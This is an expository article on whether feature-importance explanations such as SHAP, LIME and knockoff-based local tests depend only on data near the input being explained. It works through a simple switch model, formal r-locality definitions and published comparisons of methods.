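# Locality requirements for feature-importance explanations of black-box models

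## Importance at one input and importance overall

A machine-learning model takes a list of numbers describing a case, such as a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and returns a prediction. Each number is a feature, and the whole list is an input. A black-box model is one the user cannot follow, either because it has millions of internal parameters or because its owner keeps its workings secret. The user has to reason from the inputs they give it and the outputs it returns.

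Feature-importance scores are a common way of explaining a black-box model. Each score measures how strongly a feature influences the outcome or the model's output. In Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a method takes a model f and an input x with d features and returns d numbers that divide the credit or blame for the prediction f(x) among the features.

These d numbers belong to one input, and researchers call them local scores. A global score is a single number per feature for the model as a whole. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) gives the example of a model that estimates the gases in an atmosphere from its spectrum. Global scores can support a statement such as "the carbon dioxide estimate depends most on wavelengths around 4.3 micrometres", and a scientist can use this to check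 whether the model relies on physically plausible parts of the spectrum. Local scores describe the estimate from one observed spectrum and may be highest at other wavelengths.

Scores also differ in what they are meant to explain. An engineer checking a model wants to know what drives its predictions, whereas a scientist wants to learn about the world, for instance which genes play a part in a disease. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) show in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* that a feature's importance to the model can differ from its importance in the world, even when the model predicts perfectly. If a dataset contains height in both centimetres and inches, a model may use only one column, though both carry the same information about the outcome. The statistical definitions below concern an outcome Y, and they apply to a black-box model if we let Y be the model's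 output.

### A model with a switch

One small model will serve as the running example. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal variables, that is, bell-shaped with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is

f(x) = x₁ when x₂ is positive, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

The model outputs the value of feature 1 when feature 2 is positive and zero when feature 2 is negative.

A leave-one-out score gives a global view of this model. As Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, set it out, the score of a feature is the accuracy lost when the best predictor that uses every feature gives way to the best predictor that has to do without that one. With accuracy measured as the share of variance explained, the calculation is short. The output has variance 1/2. Without feature 1, the best guess is 0 everywhere, and the mean squared error is the full 1/2. All the explained variance is gone, so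 feature 1 scores 1. Without feature 2, the best guess is x₁/2, which misses by half of x₁ whichever way the switch stands. The error is then 1/4, and feature 2 scores 1/2. (The scores need not add up to 1, since each comes from a separate comparison.)

By this measure, feature 1 is the most important feature in the model. But at the input (1, −2), the output is 0, and it stays 0 if x₁ changes from 1 to 5 or to −100. As long as the switch stays where it is, the value of x₁ does not explain this prediction. At (1, 2), the output follows x₁ exactly.

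A feature's global importance score cannot be assumed to be the average of its local scores. Harel and colleagues argue that people expect some link between the two, since it would be confusing if a model for predicting loan repayment treated age as crucial overall but irrelevant for every borrower. Yet they prove that averaging fails for at least one well-founded global score, which credits a feature with the largest improvement it brings to any set of other features. Suppose that at one input a feature adds 1 when taken alone and nothing when a second feature is already known, and that at another input the reverse holds. The largest improvement is 1 at each input, so the local scores average 1. Averaging the improvements across the two inputs first gives 1/2 whether or not the second feature is known, so the global score is 1/2. The result does not rule out averaging for every kind of score.

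### Null features and false discoveries

Scores come in degrees, and a statistician who wants a guarantee needs a yes-or-no notion of irrelevance to go with them. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, call a feature null when it is independent of the outcome given all the other features. In symbols, feature j is null if

Xⱼ ⊥ Y | X₋ⱼ,

where X₋ⱼ stands for every feature except the jth and ⊥ for independence. Put differently, a null feature carries no information about the outcome once all the others are known.

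Without the condition "given the others", a test can discard useful features or keep useless ones. Candès and colleagues give the example of two fair coin flips, with an outcome of 1 if exactly one lands heads. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it, so a test that looked at one feature at a time would discard both. In other data, the same test would keep useless features because they are correlated with useful ones. The definition also counts features as null when they duplicate each other. If the data include height in both centimetres and inches, each adds nothing once the other is known, so both are null. The theory therefore assumes that no feature is completely determined by the rest.

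Neither feature of the running example is null. The output changes with x₁ when x₂ is fixed at a positive value. When x₁ is fixed at 1, the output is 1 or 0, depending on the sign of x₂.

Gimenez and Zou (2019), in *Discovering Conditionally Salient Features with Statistical Guarantees*, adapt the definition to a single input. Feature j is a local null at x if

Xⱼ ⊥ Y | X₋ⱼ = x₋ⱼ,

which means that it carries no information about the outcome when the other features are fixed at their values at x. Feature 1 is a local null at (1, −2): fix x₂ at −2, and the output is 0 whatever x₁ does. It is not a local null at (1, 2). (Gimenez and Zou assume that features and outcome have a positive joint density, which the bare model lacks. A little independent noise added to the output supplies one and changes none of these verdicts.)

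Feature 2 is not a local null at (1, −2), even though small changes to x₂ there have no effect on the output. The definition fixes only the other features and lets feature j take any of its possible values. With x₁ held at 1, moving x₂ from −2 to 3 raises the output from 0 to 1, so feature 2 is relevant at (1, −2). It is equally relevant at (1, −50), because whether a feature is a local null at an input does not depend on that feature's own value there.

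A single point also gives little basis for a claim about data, because a sample will rarely contain two cases that differ in only one feature. Gimenez and Zou therefore call feature j an r-local null at x if it is a local null at every point of the box B(x, r), which contains all inputs whose coordinates are each within r of the corresponding coordinate of x. Feature 1 is an r-local null at (1, −2) for any r up to 2. A larger box includes inputs with the switch on. As the box grows, fewer features are null throughout it, and in the limit only those that are null everywhere remain.

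The false discovery rate (FDR) of a selection procedure is the expected proportion of its selected features that are null, with the proportion counted as 0 when it selects nothing. Suppose the data for the running example also contain eight columns of pure noise, features 3 to 10, and a procedure selects features 1, 2, 5 and 9. Features 5 and 9 are null, so the proportion of false discoveries is 0.5. This proportion can vary between samples. If five samples gave 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0.25, the average would be 0.2. When a procedure controls the FDR at 0.2, no more than a fifth of its selections are null on average over samples, though the proportion in any one list may be higher.

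*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) describes a low false discovery rate as an assurance that most of the discoveries are true and replicable, which is useful to a scientist deciding whether to pay for a follow-up experiment. But the assurance applies to the population as a whole. For inputs near (1, −2), feature 1 is also a false discovery, which makes three out of the same four selected features. A guarantee about global nulls doesn't protect against this kind of error, so Gimenez and Zou define a local version of the rate, which counts selected features that are r-local nulls at a given input. They control it using knockoff copies, which are synthetic features that can trade places with the real ones.

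### Reasons to look only at the neighbourhood

Much of the case for local explanations rests on features that matter only in some regions of the input space. Gimenez and Zou take their main example from genetics. A genetic variant, A, may be associated with a disease across a whole study, yet be independent of it among people who carry another variant, B. This can happen when one mutation activates or deactivates a pathway and a second mutation on that pathway matters only while the pathway is active. They call a feature like B a "switch", and the running example is about the simplest model that contains one. Their proposed application is breast cancer, where mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes are known major causes. A researcher looking for other genetic sources of the disease would want to know which variants matter among people without those mutations, and a list drawn from the whole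 population does not show this.

A global analysis can also miss a feature that has a strong effect in a small region. If the switch in the running example moves from 0 to 2, feature 1 acts only when x₂ exceeds 2, which happens for about 2.3 per cent of inputs. Its effect there is as strong as before, but with any substantial noise its overall contribution would be hard to detect. Gimenez and Zou expect that searching within a region could make such features easier to find, though a smaller region contains fewer data points, which makes detection harder.

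A separate argument concerns what an explanation of one prediction should depend on. A score can describe a single input and still depend on data far from that input. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) raised this doubt about the most popular local methods. One of them, SHAP, is based on Shapley values from game theory. It reveals an input's features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. Features not yet revealed take values drawn from the whole population.

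At (1, −2), the Shapley scores average over the two orders in which the features can be fixed. The average output over the population is 0. If x₁ = 1 is fixed first, the expected output rises to 1/2, because x₂ is positive half the time, and fixing x₂ = −2 then returns it to 0. If x₂ = −2 is fixed first, the expected output is 0 and stays there when x₁ is fixed. Feature 1's score is therefore the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4, even though feature 1 is a local null at this input. Feature 2's score is −1/4. Amoukou and Brunel prove more generally that in models that are linear within each of several regions, a class that includes many neural networks, features that the model does not use at an input can still receive a nonzero Shapley score there.

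That 1/4 comes from the half of the population for which the switch is on. Suppose somebody retrains the model so that it returns 100x₁ instead of x₁ when x₂ is positive. The model's output is unchanged at and around (1, −2), but the score of feature 1 there rises from 1/4 to 25. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, call this problem global dependence, and cite an earlier proof that SHAP scores can differ by any amount between two models that behave identically around the input. They are particularly concerned about subgroups. One of their test cases has three groups of patients, and the formula linking measurements to outcome changes for only one group. A patient in either of the other two groups has reason to expect the same explanation as before.

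Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found a milder instance in real data, with a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. For one hot day, SHAP gave temperature a positive score, but the score turned negative when they drew the comparison days from a narrow neighbourhood of that day. Both signs match the data. Rentals rise with temperature over all days (a correlation of 0.47) but fall slightly with it among days about as hot as this one (−0.08). Because the second correlation is weak and this is a single day, the example is better evidence that the choice of comparison days can reverse a score than that hot weather reduces rentals.

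These arguments support a stricter requirement, that the score at an input should depend only on data within some radius r of it. Other work uses similar definitions. For example, *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation as a simple model that approximates the black box well on a ball of radius r around the input.

Some people want an explanation that isn't confined in this way. A patient with a high predicted risk may ask why it is higher than that of the general population, most of whom are nothing like this patient. The Shapley scores at (1, −2) make sense as an answer to that kind of question. Compared with a random member of the population, this input has a value of x₁ that would normally raise the output and a value of x₂ that cancels the rise. Someone who saw only the inputs within distance 1 of (1, −2) would find an output of 0 throughout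 and would not learn that there was a switch. For this reason, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues offer their neighbourhood scores as a complement to the usual ones, and suggest plotting the scores over a range of neighbourhood sizes.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every method has to make several assumptions, stated or not. One is the choice of reference, the thing to which the method compares the input. On that view, the bicycle model has no single correct score for temperature on a hot day until someone specifies which other days to compare it with.

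## What it means for a score to be r-local

A score depends only on nearby data if changing the distant data would not change the score. Gimenez and Zou express this by comparing populations. A method is local if it gives the same scores at an input for any two populations that are alike around that input, however they differ elsewhere.

### Scores as a function of the joint law

Suppose each case in a population has d features X, d knockoff copies X̃ and an outcome Y. (The analyst generates the copies from the features without looking at the outcome.) The joint law μ is the probability distribution of all 2d + 1 numbers taken together. For Gimenez and Zou, an explanation method is a map Φ that takes a joint law and returns a function on inputs:

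Φ(μ) = (T, T̃), where T(z) = (T₁(z), …, T_d(z)) and T̃(z) = (T̃₁(z), …, T̃_d(z)).

Here Tⱼ(z) is the score of feature j at input z, and T̃ⱼ(z) is the score of its copy at z. In the running example, the method returns four scores at each input. A global method also fits this form, since its score for each feature is a constant function of z.

The only input to Φ is the distribution of the data, not a trained model. If a method fits a regression or trains a network to compute its scores, that fitting is a step inside Φ.

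Every such map has to satisfy swap equivariance. For a set S of features, let μ_swap(S) be the joint law after each feature in S has changed places with its copy. The requirement is

Φ(μ_swap(S)) = [Φ(μ)]_swap(S) for every S.

Swapping a feature with its copy in the data swaps their two scores and leaves all other scores unchanged. Suppose a method gives two features scores of 3 and 1 and their copies scores of 0.2 and 0.1. If we swap columns X₁ and X̃₁ and run the method again, the features must score 0.2 and 1, and the copies 3 and 0.1.

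Coefficient sizes in a linear or logistic regression pass this test, as does the drop in a classifier's accuracy when the analyst disturbs one column at a time. A method that goes through the columns in order and breaks ties in favour of the earlier one fails, because the real features come first. Gimenez and Zou use the copy's score as a control for the feature's score, so a built-in advantage for the real features would bias the comparison. The requirement applies to every joint distribution, including those in which the last d columns are not valid copies.

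### The condition on the box

With B(z, r) as before for the box of radius r around z, a method Φ is r-local if, for every input z and any two joint laws μ and μ′,

μ = μ′ on B(z, r) × B(z, r) × ℝ implies Φ(μ)(z) = Φ(μ′)(z).

Two laws are equal on a region when they give the same probability to every event inside it. Here the region consists of all cases whose features and copies both lie in the box, with any outcome. Because the definition restricts both, the region stays the same under any swap. If it restricted only the features, a swap could move a case into or out of the region.

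In the running example, with input (1, −2) and r = 1, the box runs from 0 to 2 in the first coordinate and from −3 to −1 in the second, so the switch is off throughout. Changing the outcome from x₁ to 100x₁ wherever x₂ is positive does not change the law inside this box, so a 1-local method must return the same four scores as before. At (1, −0.5), the box extends up to x₂ = 0.5 and includes points where the two laws differ, so the scores may differ too.

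Locality is a property of the method, so no one can determine it from a single list of scores. One pair of laws is enough to show that a method is not local, and the retrained model of the previous section supplies such a pair for Shapley scores. Proving that a method is local requires an argument about all pairs, which is usually easy when the method first discards everything outside the box.

Neither swap equivariance nor r-locality implies the other. A regression on the whole population is swap-equivariant but generally not r-local for any finite r. A regression on the box alone that then adds 1 to the score of every real feature is r-local but not swap-equivariant. Both conditions limit what a score can respond to, but they do not guarantee that it is informative, since a method that returns 0 for everything satisfies both.

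### What follows from the definition

An r-local score is also r′-local for every larger r′, because two laws that agree on the larger box also agree on the smaller one inside it, and r-locality then gives them the same score. A claim of locality is therefore stronger when its radius is smaller. The claim that a feature is null instead gets stronger as the box grows, since fewer features stay null.

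If r is infinite, every score satisfies the condition. The box is then the whole space, so two laws that agree on it are the same law, and any map gives the same output for the same input. Global scores are thus the limiting case of the definition. If r were zero, the box would be a single point. When the features have a continuous distribution, a single point has probability zero under every law, so all such laws agree there and the score could not vary between them. Gimenez and Zou therefore require r to be positive.

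A score can still be r-local for every positive r. For example, suppose the expected outcome given the features and their copies, E[Y | X = x, X̃ = x̃], is a smooth function of x and x̃. Its partial derivatives in the 2d coordinates, taken at x = x̃ = z, depend only on the function's values arbitrarily close to that point. The absolute values of these derivatives are also swap-equivariant, because swapping a feature with its copy does not change that point.

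An r-local score may depend on the total probability of the box, because the law restricted to the box includes it. For instance, a cautious analyst could multiply every score by that probability, so that scores shrink towards zero where cases are rare. If the population then gains an equal number of people who all lie far from z, the probability of the box halves and so do the scores, though nobody near z has changed. This does not violate r-locality, since the laws before and after the addition do not agree on the box. An analyst who wants the explanation to stay the same after such an addition must require that the score depend only on the conditional law, the distribution among cases inside the box. This condition is strictly stronger than r-locality.

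In practice the analyst has a sample of n rows, and Gimenez and Zou apply the same map to the empirical measure, which gives each row probability 1/n. An r-local score at z can then depend only on the rows whose features and copies both lie in the box. To meet this requirement, their algorithm generates copies for the whole dataset, discards every row whose features or copies lie outside the box, and computes the scores from the rest.

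Requiring the copies to lie in the same neighborhood as the original features can leave few rows. In the running example, the two features are independent, so an independent fresh draw serves as a copy. Out of 10,000 rows, about 750 have their features within distance 1 of (1, −2), and only about 56 of those have their copies there as well. Copies that resemble their originals more closely would leave more rows.

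Distant data can also enter a supposedly local score by accident. If the analyst divides each column by its standard deviation over the full sample, or tunes a regression by its accuracy on all the rows, the score depends on rows outside the box even when the final fit does not use them. Distant rows also affect the copies, because an analyst normally needs the whole dataset to learn how the features are distributed. This does not violate r-locality, which restricts only how the map Φ computes the score from a law that already includes the copies.

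### Locality in the model and locality in the data

Much of the literature on explanation instead uses a map φ that takes an input x and a model f and returns d scores. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines a feature attribution this way. For such a map, it is natural to define locality in terms of the model. We say φ is local in the model at radius r if φ(x, f) = φ(x, g) whenever f and g agree on B(x, r).

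For a large class of methods this has a simple geometric meaning. Suppose an attribution is linear in the model, so that the scores of a sum of two models are the sums of their scores, and suppose a small change to the model's output everywhere changes the scores only slightly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that, for continuous models on the unit cube, each score must then be a weighted integral of the model's output,

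φⱼ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dνⱼ,ₓ(y),

where the measure νⱼ,ₓ sets the weight, possibly negative, of each region of the input space. Such a score is local in the model at radius r exactly when all the weight lies in the box. Partial dependence is an example that fails. It fixes feature j at its value in x and averages the output over the other features, so the weight spreads across the whole range of those features.

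The integral can also depend on data through its weights. For partial dependence, the weights usually follow the distribution of the other features in the population, so the score depends on distant data as well as distant values of the model. These dependences are separate, since with uniform weights the score would still depend on distant values of the model but not on the data.

Locality in the model conflicts with completeness, an axiom that many attribution methods adopt. Completeness requires the scores at x to add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a fixed baseline input. In the running example, with x = (1, −2) and baseline x′ = (1, 2), the scores must add up to 0 − 1 = −1. For a model that returns 0 everywhere, they must add up to 0. Yet the two models agree on the box of radius 1 around x, so a local method would have to give them the same scores. No method can be both local and complete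 here, and the same argument works for any baseline outside the box.

The gradient is the clearest example of a score that is local in the model. It measures how fast the output changes as each feature moves away from x. Two models that agree on some box around x, however small, have the same gradient at x. Researchers who explain neural networks often use the gradient and call it saliency.

Gimenez and Zou explain in an appendix why saliency is not a local score in their sense. They consider a network trained to predict Y from the features and their copies together. At each training point, they take the gradient of the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) with respect to every feature and every copy. This gives 2d scores per point, which smoothing could extend to the rest of the space. But the network's weights depend on the entire training set, so a training point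 in one region can influence the network's behaviour in another. In a local swap, the features exchanged with their copies depend on the input, so the swap may exchange feature 1 with its copy in one region and leave the data unchanged elsewhere. Retraining on the swapped data can change the gradients everywhere, and the new gradients need not equal the old ones with the corresponding scores exchanged.

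Linear regression gives a simple example of the effect. Suppose the outcome follows the running example and the analyst fits a straight-line model to the whole population. The best fit is x₁/2, so the gradient for feature 1 is 1/2 at every input, including (1, −2), where the true outcome is flat. If the outcome becomes 100x₁ on the other side of the switch, the gradient at (1, −2) rises to 50. A flexible network with plenty of data would probably follow the flat region much more closely, so distant points would have little influence. But the definition requires that influence to be zero, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Training a separate network at each location, using only the rows in the box, would remove the influence but discard most of the data. Gimenez and Zou instead use saliency to find promising regions and compute the actual scores with a local method.

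### Explaining a fixed model

So far Y has been a real-world outcome. To explain a trained model f, we instead set Y = f(X). The joint distribution is now that of the features, their copies and the model's output, and it no longer involves the model's training data.

Whether the gradient, used as a saliency map, is a local explanation depends on whether it is meant to explain the network or the world. The gradient is not r-local when Y is an outcome in the world and the network is a tool for learning about it, because training is then part of Φ. If the frozen network is itself the thing to explain, its gradient is the slope of E[Y | X = x, X̃ = x̃], which is r-local for every positive r. The copies score 0 because the model does not take them as inputs.

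For a fixed model, locality in the data also implies locality in the model. If f and g agree on B(z, r), then the laws of (X, X̃, f(X)) and (X, X̃, g(X)) agree on the region that the definition uses, so an r-local method gives both models the same scores at z. The converse is false. Averaging f over the box and scaling the result by a feature's population standard deviation gives a score that is local in the model but still depends on distant data.

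Setting Y = f(X) violates the assumption of a positive joint density, and not only in the running example, because the features determine the output. For a continuous output, the joint distribution lies on the graph of f, which has zero volume, so there is no density. For a classifier that returns a label, a density exists, but it is zero for every label other than the one returned. Gimenez and Zou use the assumption to write the conditional density of the outcome given the features in their proof that swapping local nulls leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Adding noise restores the assumption for a continuous model, as it did in the running example. A classifier would need a small chance of returning each of the other labels.

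The assumption that no feature is completely determined by the rest needs no change, because it does not involve the output. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that this assumption makes the set of important features unique.

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, raise a more serious objection to replacing the outcome with a model's output. In a dense neural network, any change to any feature alters the output at least slightly, so the hypothesis that a feature is null is always false. Every feature counts as a true discovery, which makes a guarantee about false discoveries true but useless. Testing at a single input does not help, because the same tiny effects are present at every input. The added noise does not help either, though it can make these effects too small to detect. The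 objection does not apply to the running example, because its output is exactly constant while the switch is off.

Burns and colleagues change the hypothesis instead. They replace a feature's value with draws that are plausible given the other features, and call the feature important if the original output is surprisingly extreme compared with the outputs for those draws. *SHAP-XRT* (2022) also works with a fixed model at one input. Its null hypothesis is that, when a set C of features is already fixed at their observed values and the rest vary at random, fixing feature j as well doesn't change the distribution of the model's response. At (1, −2), with feature 2 already fixed, the response is 0 whether or not feature 1 is fixed too, so the hypothesis holds for feature 1. If C is empty, the switch is on half the time, so fixing x₁ = 1 changes the distribution of the response and the hypothesis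 fails. This second result depends on the model's behavior where the switch is on, as the Shapley score of 1/4 did.

### Earlier axioms for influence scores

Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017) treated an explanation as a function of the data before Gimenez and Zou did. In *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, they study maps that take a dataset, a label of 1 or −1 for each point, and a point of interest x, and return a score for each feature. A positive score means that, for points similar to x, raising the feature's value makes the label of x more likely.

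They impose six axioms:

- moving the whole dataset by a fixed vector leaves the scores unchanged;
- rotating or reflecting the dataset rotates or reflects the scores in the same way;
- the scores vary continuously with the data;
- exchanging the two labels everywhere changes nothing;
- a further point with a higher value of a feature cannot lower that feature's score if it shares the label of x, and cannot raise it if it has the other label;
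- when the other labels are random, the expected scores are zero.

The measures that satisfy all six are those of the form

φ(x) = Σ (y − x) · α(‖y − x‖) · s(y),

where the sum runs over the other points y, s(y) is 1 if y has the same label as x and −1 if not, and α is a non-negative function of distance.

The reflection axiom is closely related to swap equivariance. If the data contain the copies as extra columns, exchanging a feature with its copy is a reflection of the enlarged space, so under the axiom their scores are exchanged too, as swap equivariance requires. The axiom is much broader, since it also covers rotations that mix unrelated features such as age and income.

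The six axioms do not include locality. Sliwinski and colleagues note that one might expect α to fall with distance, but that their axioms do not imply this. As a result, two measures that satisfy all six axioms can give opposite explanations. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a 40-year-old, and the dataset contains two other applicants, a 45-year-old who was also refused and an 80-year-old who was accepted. If α is 1 at every distance, the score of age is 5 − 40 = −35, which suggests that being older helps. If α is one over the squared distance, the score is 5/25 − 40/1600 = 0.175, which suggests that being older hurts.

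Sliwinski and colleagues use the inverse-square choice in their experiment on photographs of faces. It is not r-local for any finite r, because a point at distance 100 still counts for a hundredth as much as a point at distance 1, so enough distant points can outweigh the nearby ones. Choosing an α that falls continuously to zero at distance r and stays there gives an r-local member of the family, but this is a further choice that has to be defended on other grounds.

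These measures are also subject to an error that locality does not prevent. Sliwinski and colleagues applied theirs to 398,684 records from a Chicago police system that scores people's risk of involvement in a shooting. The system does not use race, yet for one person the measure gave race an influence of 38.55, compared with 22.12 for past narcotics arrests, which the system does use. This happened because race was correlated with features the system uses. Restricting the data to a box would not have removed the problem, because features can be correlated inside a box too. The knockoff copies are meant to separate a feature's own contribution from that of its correlates.

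## Which explanation methods meet the requirement

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that classifies a patient as diabetic. SHAP gives the patient's body mass index a negative score, while Integrated Gradients, another popular method, gives it a positive one.

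These methods compare the input with different things, some of them far from it. To see which methods rely on distant data, we can fix the model and set Y = f(X), so that distant data can affect the explanation only through the explanation method and not through training. This makes the test easier to pass, since the influence of training data is what disqualified the gradients of trained networks.

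### Shapley values with a population baseline

SHAP takes a model, an input x and a set of reference rows, normally a sample of the whole population. It needs a rule for what the model returns when only some of the features are known, and this rule is the value function. For a set S of known features, the usual choice is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)],

where the known features keep their values in x and the remaining ones, S̄, take the values they have in a random member of the population. The Shapley value of feature j is an average of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over sets S of other features, in which every size of S counts equally. With two features,

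φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})],

and φ₂ is the same with the roles exchanged.

In the running example at (1, −2), v({1}) is ½ and the other three values are 0, which gives the scores of 0.25 and −0.25 found earlier.

As Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out, this kind of Shapley value averages scores that each use a single reference row. A row with the switch off gives feature 1 a score of 0, and a row (a, b) with b positive gives it a score of ½(1 − a). All of feature 1's 0.25 therefore comes from rows more than 2 away from the input.

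The retrained model that returns 100x₁ already showed that SHAP is not 1-local, and changing the data while keeping the model shows the same. Suppose the sign of x₂ is reversed in every row of the original population where it lies between −1 and 0. These rows make up 34.1 per cent of the population and lie outside the box of radius 1 around (1, −2) both before and after the change. If the copies are independent draws from each population, the joint laws also agree on the box. The switch is now on in 84.1 per cent of rows, which raises v({1}) from 0.5 to 0.841 and leaves the other three values at 0. Feature 1's score becomes ½ × 0.841, or about 0.42, and feature 2's becomes −0.42.

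A larger radius makes the effect smaller but does not remove it. The box of radius 5 extends from −7 to 3 in x₂. Moving the few rows with x₂ above 3 to somewhere below −7 lowers feature 1's score from 0.25 to 0.2493. The definition allows no change, but a similar move changes the score for every finite radius.

Other value functions do not solve the problem. The conditional version averages the output over members of the population who share the known values, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Sarpong and Commey note that it agrees with the usual version when the features are independent, so here it also gives 0.25 and 0.42. Even with dependent features, v(∅) is an average over the whole population. A third version replaces the population with one fixed baseline point. It needs no reference data, but for any input more than r from the baseline, it depends on the model's output outside the box. Integrated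 Gradients, which adds up gradients along a line from the baseline to the input, has the same problem.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model around the input and uses its coefficients as scores. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe the steps. LIME draws artificial points from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the data, wherever the input happens to be. It runs the black box on each point and fits a linear regression to the outputs, with a penalty on large coefficients. Each point z has a weight that falls with its distance from x,

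exp(−‖z − x‖² / 2σ²),

and the default width σ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features.

This weight is positive at every distance, so a change in the model anywhere can change the coefficients. We can calculate the size of this effect in the running example if we ignore the penalty. With two features, σ is about 1.06. Multiplying a normal density by the weight gives another normal density, here centred on (0.47, −0.94) with a standard deviation of 0.73 in each coordinate. LIME's effective neighbourhood is thus centred less than halfway from the population mean to the input. The coefficient of feature 1 equals the share of the total weight for which the switch is on, 0.098. If the model returns 100x₁ instead of x₁ when the switch is on, the coefficient is 9.8. Reducing σ to 0.5 lowers the coefficient for the original model to about 0.0002, but no positive σ makes it zero.

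A kernel that fell to zero at distance r would remove this influence, but a few extreme rows could still change the coefficients if the model is curved inside the box. Such rows can raise a column's standard deviation, which changes how the artificial points are spread there.

LIME's code for tabular data is even less local, according to Ghalebikesabi and colleagues. It divides each feature's range into bins at the quantiles of the data and records only whether an artificial value falls in the same bin as the input's value. An artificial point's weight then depends on how many features match. For the input (1, 1, 1), the point (1, 1, 10000) can receive more weight than (1, 2, 2) because it matches in two features instead of one. With four bins per feature in the running example, −2 and −50 both fall in the lowest quarter, so (1, −50) counts as a perfect match for (1, −2).

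### How well explanations fit near the input

These failures would matter less if distant points had little effect in practice. Laugel and colleagues tested this in 2018 on 1,000 points arranged in two half-moons, with a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) as the black box. They measured what they call local fidelity, which is how well LIME's linear model at an input reproduces the forest's classifications of new points drawn uniformly from a ball around that input.

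LIME's local fidelity was markedly worse in small balls around the three inputs examined than in large ones, although a local explanation should be most accurate close to its input. LIME also fitted boundaries with similar slopes at all three inputs, while the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each one, so LIME had captured the classifier's overall shape but missed the local detail.

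Laugel and colleagues then tried a narrower kernel, with the width tuned for each dataset, and a new method, Local Surrogate. Local Surrogate searches outwards from the input for the nearest point that the black box classifies differently, then fits a linear model to samples around that point. The table gives average local fidelity, measured as area under the ROC curve (AUC), in a ball whose radius is 5 per cent of the distance from the input to the farthest data point. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

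| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The narrower kernel helped clearly on the half-moons but very little on the four real datasets. Local Surrogate did best throughout, but it isn't r-local for any fixed r. If the nearest point where the predicted class changes is 50 units away, the explanation is based on points about 50 units away. Local fidelity measures how well an explanation describes the model near the input, whereas locality limits what can alter the explanation, so a method can do well on one and fail the other.

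The more recent *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of distant points. It compares methods across five datasets, three types of classifier and six kernel widths. One of them, LEMON (2023), fits a linear model as LIME does, but draws its artificial points only from a ball around the input. On average, LEMON's error in reproducing the black box was 47 per cent lower than LIME's. For a neural network on the wine dataset, the error at LIME's default width was 0.499 for LIME and 0.273 for LEMON. At a width of 0.1, it was 0.064 for LIME and 0.007 for LEMON. The paper also proposes HF-LIME, which still samples from a ball but fits a nonlinear model. It lowered the error by a further 32 per cent relative to LEMON, though LEMON did slightly better in a few settings.

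The comparison favours the ball-based methods to some extent, because the test points come from the same kind of ball as their training points. Rawal and colleagues object to this style of evaluation in general, because they think a score for fidelity on an artificial neighbourhood merely reflects one choice of sensitivity analysis. The results of Shrestha and colleagues are good evidence that LIME describes the model poorly inside the ball, but weaker evidence that LEMON's scores are the better explanation.

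LEMON and HF-LIME meet the definition when the model, the scaling of the features and the radius of the ball are fixed, provided the population has data throughout the ball. Their scores then depend only on the model's output inside it. But the ball can be very large. For the 13 features of the wine data, LIME's default width gives a radius of about 14, which covers practically every wine in the dataset if the features are measured in standard deviations. A width of 0.1 gives a radius of about 0.5. Shrestha and colleagues remark that the default width is too large to count as local.

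Other recent work evaluates explanations by criteria that don't include locality. *ABLE* (2025) requires fidelity near the input and stability, meaning that a little noise or a new random seed should not change the explanation much. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) removes the features that a method ranks highest and computes a fidelity score from the effect on the model's predictions. For one neural network, LIME scored 0.984 and SHAP 0.839 with three features removed, but their scores were nearly the same (0.734 and 0.735) with 82 removed. This kind of test depends only on how a method orders the features, so it can't show whether distant data influenced that order.

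### Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and change the reference distribution. In their Neighbourhood SHAP, the features outside S take values from

n(x*_S̄ | x) ∝ exp(−D(x_S̄, x*_S̄)² / σ²) · r(x*_S̄ | x),

where r(· | x) is the reference distribution of ordinary SHAP, D is a distance such as the Euclidean one, and σ is a bandwidth chosen by the analyst. In practice this means giving more weight to reference rows that resemble the input. A new bandwidth changes only the weights, so the analyst can try many values without running the model again.

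The scores approach those of ordinary SHAP as σ grows. They approach 0 as σ shrinks, because the input is then compared only with nearly identical cases. For feature 1 at (1, −2), the score is 0.25 with ordinary SHAP, 0.069 with σ = 2, 0.0017 with σ = 1, and less than 10⁻⁸ with σ = 0.5.

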